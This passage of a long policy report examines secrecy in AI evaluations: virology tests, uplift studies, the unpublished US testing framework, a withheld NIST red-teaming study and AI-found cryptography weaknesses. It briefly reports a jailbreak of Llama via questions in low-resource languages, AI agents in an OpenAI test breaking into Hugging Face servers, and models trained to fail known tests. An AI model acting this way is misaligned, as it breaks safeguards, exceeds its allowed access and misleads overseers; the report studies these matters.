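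Once nearly every strong model passes a test, a company can no longer use it to determine which of its models need more protection. In 2025, an answer key to the VCT might have given a reader knowledge that no public model could provide, but as models learn to answer such questions, secrecy does less to keep that knowledge from people who might misuse it. The main remaining benefit of secrecy may be to keep the test results valid, and for that purpose SecureBio needs to restrict only the tests it still uses.

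People who accept the scores still disagree about what they imply. AI Frontiers argued that publicly available virology models increase the risk of a biological attack by orders of magnitude, because they could give hundreds of millions of people skills previously limited to a few hundred leading virologists. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, were less sure. They considered the VCT more informative than other published tests, but multiple-choice questions cannot measure manual skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory. They saw a low score as good evidence that a model poses little additional risk, but a high score as ambiguous.

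Ho and Berg nevertheless thought that Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but had not established that it was. OpenAI took a similar precaution that year. Companies can therefore act on a test's results before people agree on what the scores mean.

### Harmless tasks as substitutes

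The most direct test would be to watch whether people with an AI model could make a weapon, but researchers cannot do this safely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, also states that researchers who carry out such a study, or merely publish its results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

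Researchers often use proxy tasks, which resemble dangerous work but are harmless. For example, they might ask participants to grow low-risk bacteria or synthesise a medicine. In an uplift study, some participants get help from an AI model while others have only the internet, and the difference in their success measures how much the model helps. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit, funded a large study of this kind, in which novices attempted a multi-step laboratory procedure.

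Proxy tasks avoid much of the secrecy around the VCT. Participants learn nothing dangerous, and researchers can describe the procedure fully enough for others to repeat it. But the results may still be sensitive. If the study found that a particular model made novices much more successful, people with bad intentions would learn from the announcement which model to use. The forum required an independent board of biosafety and national security experts to review all the results before publication and decide when to release them.

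Nobody knows how closely success at a proxy task matches success at making a weapon. Ho and Berg point out that a study can overestimate the danger if the task is too simple or if the organisers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It can underestimate the danger if participants have only a few weeks and are less determined than a real attacker. A more realistic task would reduce these errors but bring back the legal and safety problems that the proxy was meant to avoid. The VCT is a compromise, since its questions concern real methods but answering them doesn't require handling a virus.

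Evidence from uplift studies is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier studies found little or no effect, but these often had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. In a more recent study, models without safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with the internet alone.

### Tiered access to biological data

Restricting test questions does not restrict the biological data that models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for controlling access to that data. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels range from data about general patterns in certain viruses to data about variants more dangerous than those found in nature. The levels are based on the ability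 a model could gain by training on the data, so a table of measurements that looks harmless to a human reader could belong in a high level.

The developers of two biological models left certain virus data out of training, and the models performed worse on related tasks. When researchers later trained one of them on such data, it improved. Leaving data out therefore gives only limited protection if a user can find it elsewhere and add it, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data as well as the models.

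The proposed controls become stricter with each level and include limits on how much a user can download, logs of who opened what, and hidden markers to help trace a leak. For especially sensitive data, the proposal recommends trusted research environments, which some health researchers already use for patient records. A scientist sends a program to the secured data instead of receiving a copy, and staff check the results before releasing them. The weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data would have to stay inside the environment.

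Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary. They assume that a model needs data about what viruses do to learn the most worrying abilities, but some models already predict how well viruses thrive from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, restricting data at the higher levels would achieve much less. The proposal also applies mainly to new data, because published data cannot be withdrawn. Unlike many secrecy rules, it calls for policymakers to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing would save lives.

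Other proposals set tiers for what a model will tell its users. *BioTIER* (2026), the source of SecureBio's list of content to refuse, recommends that developers remove the most dangerous content from training data and have models refuse to provide it to anyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. Verified scientists could get less dangerous material under their institutions' supervision, and everything else would be open. This would require a system for verifying scientists, and none is yet in widespread use for AI and biology. The system would also have to work as well for researchers at small universities as for those at famous institutes.

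Tiered answers suit a chatbot better than a specialised biological model. Such a model may turn one genetic sequence into another without representing the user's intent, so it cannot refuse a request. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that safety must depend mainly on controls outside these models. It describes access ranging from weights that anyone can download, through models open only to vetted researchers, to models that stay on the developer's servers.

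### What outsiders lose

Bengio and colleagues list secrecy as one reason the risk of AI-assisted weapons remains so uncertain. Much of the relevant data is classified, especially data on how states use AI. Companies report their own tests in varying detail and withhold some results entirely because they consider them sensitive. This secrecy affects even laboratories that take precautions, because readers cannot easily tell a careful test with a secret method from a careless one.

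Ho and Berg cited Anthropic's published account of Claude Opus 4 as an example of an evaluation report with missing details. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the model's help. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a score five times that of people who had only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the threshold would seem to be 125%. This would make sense if the scale went above 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores. It also did not publish the grading rubric, which might have helped an attacker. Knowing the maximum score would not have helped one, so Ho and Berg doubted that information hazards fully explained the missing details.

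Readers who see an average score but not the transcripts also cannot check how well the evaluation was run. Testers may have given up after the first refusal instead of trying hard to get a dangerous answer, which would make the model look safer than it is. A grader may have accepted an answer that sounded expert but would have failed in the laboratory, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

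Private tests also make it difficult to compare companies. In 2025, nobody outside the companies could tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although the two companies' models were broadly similar in ability. In August 2026, NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, described a working group that will try to improve comparisons without exchanging questions, data or model weights. Its members will compare definitions and the threats each test is meant to cover. This could show that two companies define "novice" differently, but it would not reveal errors in either company's answer key.

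The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains in general terms that the company removed company secrets, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that might change. Only the second category was removed to prevent misuse, and readers cannot tell which reason applies to a given gap unless Anthropic marks it. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi criticized Google's reports more sharply, for mentioning tests from which the company had learned a lot without giving the results. He also found several instances of this in Anthropic's much longer report.

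### Publishing scores without the questions

Publishing only the scores is often a reasonable compromise, because it lets governments and the public follow how quickly models are improving without teaching anyone how to grow a pathogen. Scores can also put pressure on companies, even if their customers never see the questions. According to the Center for AI Safety, xAI added safeguards to its models as a result of the VCT study.

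Scores alone are easy to misread. Human experts averaged 22.1% on the VCT, 40% on the virology questions that OpenAI used and 31% on the newer pathogen test. The differences could reflect harder questions, stricter marking or a different choice of experts. A score of 45% would be about twice the human average on the VCT but only five points above it on the questions OpenAI used. The VCT has also changed from 322 questions to 279, so old and new scores may not measure quite the same thing.

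Companies could solve part of this problem by publishing the number of questions, the range of possible scores, how they chose and tested the human experts, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities and whether its safeguards were switched off. SecureBio already commits to disclosing the tests it ran, the tools it used and the version of the model it examined. None of this would help someone make a weapon, and it would have answered Ho and Berg's question about the 125% threshold.

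Someone independent has to read a test's questions to judge whether they are any good. Thousands of scientists know enough virology to spot a mistake in a biological test, but nearly everyone who can recognise a wrong answer in a nuclear test works for a government or holds a government clearance. An outside virologist could find an error in the Virology Capabilities Test and report it without describing the question, whereas an outsider who doubted the National Nuclear Security Administration's indicators would have to persuade the agency to check them.

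## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

In 2026 the US government created classified tests of how well AI models can hack and a classified threshold for deciding which models officials should examine before release. These were new secrets about AI itself, unlike the decades-old secrets the government was protecting when it tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The White House also completed a framework that sets out how companies take part in testing. Officials say the framework isn't classified, but they have declined to publish it.

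### From testing agreements to an executive order

The government's civilian testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. On 5 May 2026 the Center announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing in classified settings. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies also supply versions with reduced safeguards, which testers need because a model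 that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one.

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, led the White House to plan a larger programme. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. A commentary reproduced in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* compared the leaked draft with the final order and found only one major difference, a cut in the government review period from 90 days to 30.

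On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave a group of agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves that determination to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director at the White House. The government can classify these tests because it writes them.

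The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to confidentiality, security and non-disclosure requirements. The developer can also help officials choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

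The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order puts no limit on how long these partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus would fall outside the order if it was poor at finding software flaws. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, so a company can decline to take part.

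The programme looked less voluntary after 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export control law against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended public access worldwide, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit to obtain the framework. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the decision to impose them apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around a model's safeguards, and that it did not rest on any formal test or agreed threshold.

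Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company received approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI must have taken note of what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can now control releases without rules from Congress or public standards.

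### Complete but unpublished

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was ready. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The official still would not describe the framework's contents and told Axios that if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials briefed a handful of companies the next day and told them that the government would not release the text. The officials also said they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

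Reports differ on how much the companies already knew. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But just before the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both may be accurate if the draft lacked the final terms. A month later, only a few people had seen the framework, and officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

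Leaving the framework unclassified spared the White House the duties that come with classification, such as setting a declassification date. It also means agencies cannot withhold the framework under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for properly classified records. They would need another exemption, such as those for trade secrets or internal deliberations.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy used this law to ask four agencies for the framework's text, its participants and its legal basis, and on 1 September it sued to get a faster answer. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds.

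On 9 September, 28 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, urged Trump to publish the framework. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported no sign of when he might do so. Neither the government nor the companies had to release review results or disclose who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had chosen to reveal that his company submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

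Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. On 3 December officials met the leading companies to discuss a separate accord on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on for auditors and board committees but mentions no plan to release the framework. It therefore appears to have remained unpublished into December.

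### Threshold, methods and results

Publishing the threshold for review would have different effects from publishing a test or a model's score. The framework is separate from all three because it concerns procedure.

| Item | What readers would learn | Main risk of publishing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which abilities lead to a review | Developers could aim just below it | Classified |
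| Test methods | The tasks and how officials score them | Attackers could copy techniques; developers could prepare their models | Classified |
| Results | How well a particular model can hack | Attackers could learn which model to use | No duty to publish |
| Framework | Steps, deadlines, terms and participants | None that the White House has explained | Unclassified but withheld |

The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons for secrecy, so the arguments for it come mostly from other people. They are strongest for the test methods. A realistic hacking test may contain software flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would give those flaws to attackers. Developers who knew the tasks could also distort the results, since a company that wants to avoid a government review has a reason to make its model fail.

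The threshold is less revealing but could still be useful to an adversary. If the NSA said it was worried about models that could break into a certain kind of system, foreign intelligence services might infer that such systems were hard to defend.

Results are most sensitive before a model's release. A columnist for Semafor argued that the programme's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could be valuable for both attack and defence, and the government would want to keep it private anyway. The argument is weaker once the public can use the model, because other people can then measure its abilities.

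The columnist also thought critics were wrong to fear hidden rules, because the science of testing is so immature that there isn't much to hide yet. If so, publishing the framework would do little harm. Officials may want to revise it as they learn more, but they could publish the revisions too.

### What the critics want to know

Few of the critics want the government to publish everything. The 28 groups accept that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. They object mainly to the secrecy of the standards and procedures, which they say puts smaller developers at a disadvantage and leaves Congress less informed as it writes its own rules.

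A start-up might find that a model it is training is good at finding software flaws. The company can't look up the threshold, and if officials haven't briefed it, it doesn't know what it would have to hand over or what would happen if the review overran. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the government would vet only top-tier products from US developers, which might exempt the start-up, but no published text confirms this. If the start-up releases the model's weights and the government then objects, the company can't recall copies already downloaded.

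De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes rules that would make the process more predictable without requiring the government to publish any tests. A developer should be able to tell before the end of a training run whether its model will face review. The review should have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. A developer that disagreed with a decision should get written reasons and an appeal. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided.

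Early access is valuable, so the choice of trusted partners creates a risk of favouritism. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress gave the hypothetical example of a president granting one political party early access before an election and denying it to the other. Without published criteria or a list of partners, outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism.

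Another concern is that nobody outside the responsible agencies checks the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes an outside assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The outside assessment would take more time, but it would let other experts find mistakes without making the tests public.

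Secrecy about the tests may also hinder safety research elsewhere. In July 2026 AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that researchers working on this kind of failure cannot know whether the government's review tests for it. They may duplicate work officials have already done, or assume that officials have tested for a danger when nobody has.

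### Does the comparison with export controls hold?

De Mooy's main precedent is export control. For decades the US has published technical limits for products with both civilian and military uses, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of computer hardware. Companies could work out their obligations from these limits while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. De Mooy thinks the government could treat AI similarly, with a public screen to decide which models to review and classified tests for the review.

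Key length is easy to use as a limit because programmers choose it, whereas a model's hacking ability emerges during training and the developer has to measure it afterwards. That ability can also change without any change to the model's weights. In May, before Trump signed the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) pointed out that today's systems get their abilities from the model, computing power and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It recommended selecting developers for review instead of individual models.

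The closest equivalent to key length is the computing power used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. If the computing power needed for a given performance still halves about every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. De Mooy acknowledges that further training can also add abilities at little cost, and so uses computing power to select models for closer examination, not to measure risk.

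A threshold based on ability would be more relevant but harder to publish exactly. A company can't apply a threshold such as "a score of 60% on the NSA's test" if it can't see the test. Officials could instead describe the ability in words, for example a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. Google DeepMind's public safety framework describes some of its thresholds this way. Two developers might interpret such a description differently, but each would at least know when to ask the government.

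In the 1990s, US software companies complied with export rules by selling versions with shorter encryption keys abroad, and these products really were weaker, as the government intended. An AI developer that knew the exact test, however, could train its model to fail while keeping most of the model's hacking ability. This is a reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide a general description of the ability or the deadline for a decision.

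The comparison therefore supports a deliberately broad public screen followed by a classified test. The screen would flag some harmless models for unnecessary review, and it would miss some efficient but dangerous ones unless officials updated it often. But developers would know far more than they do now.

The export control action against Anthropic in June had no such published threshold. Export rules assign listed items to control categories, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. A Biden administration rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The essay therefore concludes that the Commerce Department probably could not have relied on the published list to control Anthropic's models.

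### A study withheld without classification

The government can also keep research from the public simply by not releasing it. In October 2024, around 40 AI researchers spent two days trying to defeat the safeguards of several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. For example, they got Meta's Llama model to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They also tested NIST's guidance on AI risks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use.

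NIST completed a report but did not publish it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected opposition to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that similar studies had been very difficult to release even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the political motive rests on unnamed sources and is not established.

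Some of the findings might have justified a delay. Describing the language trick could have helped people misuse Llama, and Meta could not repair the copies users had already downloaded. But the criticism of NIST's categories could hardly have helped an attacker, and would have been useful to anyone who relied on the guidance. Because nobody had classified the report, NIST could withhold all of it without marking which portions were sensitive. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing.

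The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also stopped publishing. De Mooy wrote that the administration reportedly told it to end its public reports on AI models within days of the June order. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the Center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the Center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought closer ties could bring the Center more influence and money.

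### Sharing with other governments' institutes

Governments also have to decide what their testers may tell each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a method for deciding what to share, meant for the British AI safety institute and its American counterpart, which later became the Center. Both belonged to an international network of institutes, but they had better access to information than most members because leading AI companies were based in their countries.

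Thurnherr first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, agreement or technical skill within the network. If it would, she asks whether the information is proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, an institute should share the information by default. If either is clearly yes, it should keep the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a close ally. If the answers are unclear, it should decide case by case.

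The things she would share by default include standards for which models to test and how, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software such as Inspect, which the British institute developed. She puts detailed test methods in the uncertain group because they can include techniques for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. She would normally withhold detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies and access to unreleased models. Test results for an unreleased model are also in the most restricted group, but they move to the uncertain group once the company releases the model.

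Sharing standards could spare companies conflicting demands in different countries and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. But companies might stop cooperating with an institute that shared too much, particularly if it had no power to compel them. Thurnherr also warns that institutes could become too similar. If they all adopted one institute's test, they might all miss a serious flaw in it.

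Under this method, the US should probably tell its partners how it chooses models for review, information that the June order put into a classified process. However, Thurnherr was writing about general standards, and a threshold based on the hacking skills that most worry the NSA could reveal more than such standards would. Her categories are also tentative, and she expects them to need frequent revision.

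The US would benefit from sharing too. The Associated Press reported that the American Center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Sharing could let it learn from tests it can't afford to run. But Conner notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute might have to wait until the American review ends to begin its own tests.

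## The encryption weaknesses found by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had a clearer reason for secrecy in late 2026 than the White House, which has not explained what harm publishing its testing framework would do. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects internet traffic. The companies wanted everyone to replace the vulnerable systems, but they did not want to teach anyone how to attack them.

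Much of this cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create and hard to solve. In RSA, a computer multiplies two very large prime numbers, and an eavesdropper has to work out which two. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. People trust them because experts have searched for decades without finding a fast way to solve them on ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so NIST published replacements, known as the post-quantum standards, in 2024.

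### What the companies published and withheld

The companies published a short joint statement but no technical paper. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* dates the statement to 5 December. According to the text on OpenAI's website, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Even a programmer who followed the specification perfectly would therefore have built a vulnerable product.

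| Question | What the companies disclosed | What they did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| What is weak? | The mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The names of the affected systems |
| What is unaffected? | NIST's post-quantum standards | Which older systems, if any, the models failed to weaken |
| How serious is it? | Not an immediate threat to the public | What an attack would cost |
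| How did they find it? | Separately, while testing unreleased models | The methods and the names of the models |
| When did they find it? | "In recent months" | The exact dates |
| Who knows the details? | The US government and people with restricted access | How many people have access and who approves them |

The companies declined to publish their methods and exact discovery dates. A rival could use the dates alone to estimate which generation of models was good enough to find the weaknesses, and so how soon its own models might do the same.

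The companies announced their access limits only in general terms. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement gives no end date for these measures. It also does not explain whether the government, which the companies consulted closely about what to disclose and when, could have stopped them from disclosing more.

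Some people outside the two companies and the government also knew something. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on "something" that was a big deal, and that he couldn't give all the details yet (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). Cloudflare was one of eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that had jointly backed faster replacement of encryption systems on 2 December.

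### Two government statements on one day

The government had acknowledged the discoveries earlier that day in two statements. ITPro's *Confused by warnings* quotes both. In one, the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. It considered these discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly concluded that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

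ITPro treated this as a disagreement between the government and its own agency. Steve Povolny of Exabeam, a security company, told ITPro that the statements addressed different questions, and their wording supports him. The agencies jointly ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread. An attack that only a rich state could afford, and only against a few targets, could be an immediate threat without being a widespread one. The NSA's own warning also covered the combined danger from AI and quantum computers, while the joint assessment covered only AI.

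The two statements also had different audiences. The NSA was advising the owners of national security systems, which handle intelligence, military command and classified data, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Some of their secrets have to last for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A threat to such messages can therefore be significant long before anyone can carry out an attack. Suppose a spy agency records an encrypted message in 2026 that needs to stay secret for 20 years. The sender replaces the vulnerable system in 2028, but that doesn't protect the copy the agency already has. If the agency develops a practical attack in 2035, it can read the message 11 years too early.

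The agencies did not publish the evidence for their assessment. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the joint statement named no affected systems and set no specific timelines. Readers could not tell whether "not immediate" meant one year or ten, which a company needs to know to decide how much to spend on replacing its equipment.

### The lattice papers

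On 30 November, two days before the government's statements, Anthropic published four papers about a different kind of cryptography. News reports often linked these papers to the NSA's warning, but OpenAI and Anthropic later confirmed that the withheld weaknesses were unrelated to the papers.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, which in cryptography can have hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Both use structured lattices, whose extra mathematical pattern makes the systems more efficient but might also help an attacker.

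Anthropic's main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to solve some of these problems. As keys get longer, the work required grows more slowly than with earlier methods, so the new method would overtake them, but only with keys far longer than anyone uses. At real key lengths it is much slower than existing attacks, according to Anthropic's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic tried to extend the method into a practical attack and could not.

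Outside cryptographers checked the work before publication, including several from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers. The group estimated that the number of quantum operations needed to break today's encryption this way would be at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Three independent researchers told NPR that the necessary machine would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

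Anthropic could publish these papers because nobody can use the attack, and the findings are useful to cryptographers. It wanted other researchers to test the results, find their limits and design stronger standards. The main paper lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower but may be harder to attack. Designers benefit from learning this now, while organisations are still early in adopting the new standards.

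Publication still carries some risk because, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reported, the review group expects researchers to improve the attack soon. But even a large improvement would leave the attack far from practical, and cryptographers would probably anticipate the improvement.

The attack on HAWK that Anthropic published in July was much closer to practical, but HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026), Anthropic's result reduced the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, which they could do because nobody depended on it. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret are in systems that people already use and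 that nobody can withdraw overnight.

### Why nobody can issue a patch

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the vendor and agree on a deadline, often 90 days. The vendor releases a patch, and the researchers publish the details once users have had a chance to install it. The flaw has to stay secret for only a few months, and few people need to know about it.

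This works well for coding errors, including those in cryptographic software. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found such errors in two widely used libraries, OpenSSL and wolfSSL. The libraries' developers could correct the code without changing the mathematics. According to *Quantum Security & PQC*, however, fixing a weakness in an algorithm's design requires changing its parameters or using a different algorithm.

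No single vendor can make that change for everyone. A website can't stop supporting an old algorithm until its visitors' browsers support the new one. Some devices also use cryptography to check that their built-in software is genuine, and the NSA warns that this check may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It advises owners to list everything that depends on vulnerable algorithms, plan to replace hardware where necessary, and include the new standards in purchasing contracts. It also advises them to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

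The upgrade takes years. American and British officials had set a goal of finishing it by the start of 2031, mainly for large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. ITPro cites a report that only 27% of companies are on track to take the necessary precautions in time.

If OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told every organisation that needed to act about the weaknesses, they would have had to trust a very large number of people. By the calculation Conjecture used for its own secrets, 1,000 people who are each 99.9% reliable have only a 37% chance of all keeping a secret. The companies therefore reversed the usual order and asked people to replace the vulnerable systems before telling them what was wrong.

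### What a vague warning gives away

A warning without details can still help an attacker. The statements disclosed that the weaknesses were in mathematics rather than code, that they affected systems in use, and that AI models could find them. The advice to move to post-quantum standards also hinted that the weaknesses were in methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, since those standards replace such methods but would do little to repair a weakness in a cipher such as AES.

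Outsiders began guessing immediately. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, saw two possible explanations for the NSA's advice. Either a laboratory had found a faster way to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms on ordinary computers, or the NSA was worried about the lattice attack. Three days later, the companies' statement ruled out the lattice explanation. They had good reason to clear up the confusion, but the statement also left outsiders with fewer explanations to consider.

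The defenders' actions also hinted at which systems were affected. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. This does not establish that P-256 was affected, because quantum computers threaten it too. But attackers can see which algorithms well-informed companies abandon first, because the companies can hardly replace public systems in secret.

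The clues were probably of little use to a major intelligence agency, which would have been studying RSA and elliptic curves anyway. The news alone that AI models had succeeded, an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, may have been more useful.

The agencies could have revealed less by repeating their existing advice. Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. In October the NSA (2026) announced further measures, and in November it co-published questions for organisations to ask their suppliers. However, many organisations had ignored such advice for years because the danger from quantum computers seemed distant. News of an actual discovery gave them a stronger reason to hurry.

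A zero-knowledge proof might let outsiders check how serious the December findings are without seeing the method. Such a proof convinces readers that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Google used one earlier in 2026 when it published an improved quantum attack on elliptic-curve signatures without releasing the quantum circuits. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), Ivezic defended this as responsible disclosure. A similar proof for the December findings would probably have to identify the affected system, which OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen not to do.

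### Cryptographers and critics

Few cryptographers object to companies looking for such weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic cited Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist and member of the review group, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because only surviving such attacks makes it more trustworthy. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, since the world was already choosing new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026).

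These are arguments for doing the research, and they don't settle how much of it to publish. Goldwasser's point could support either publishing quickly or waiting. If adversaries will soon find the weaknesses anyway, defenders need to know about them quickly, but even a short delay gives defenders time to replace the most important systems.

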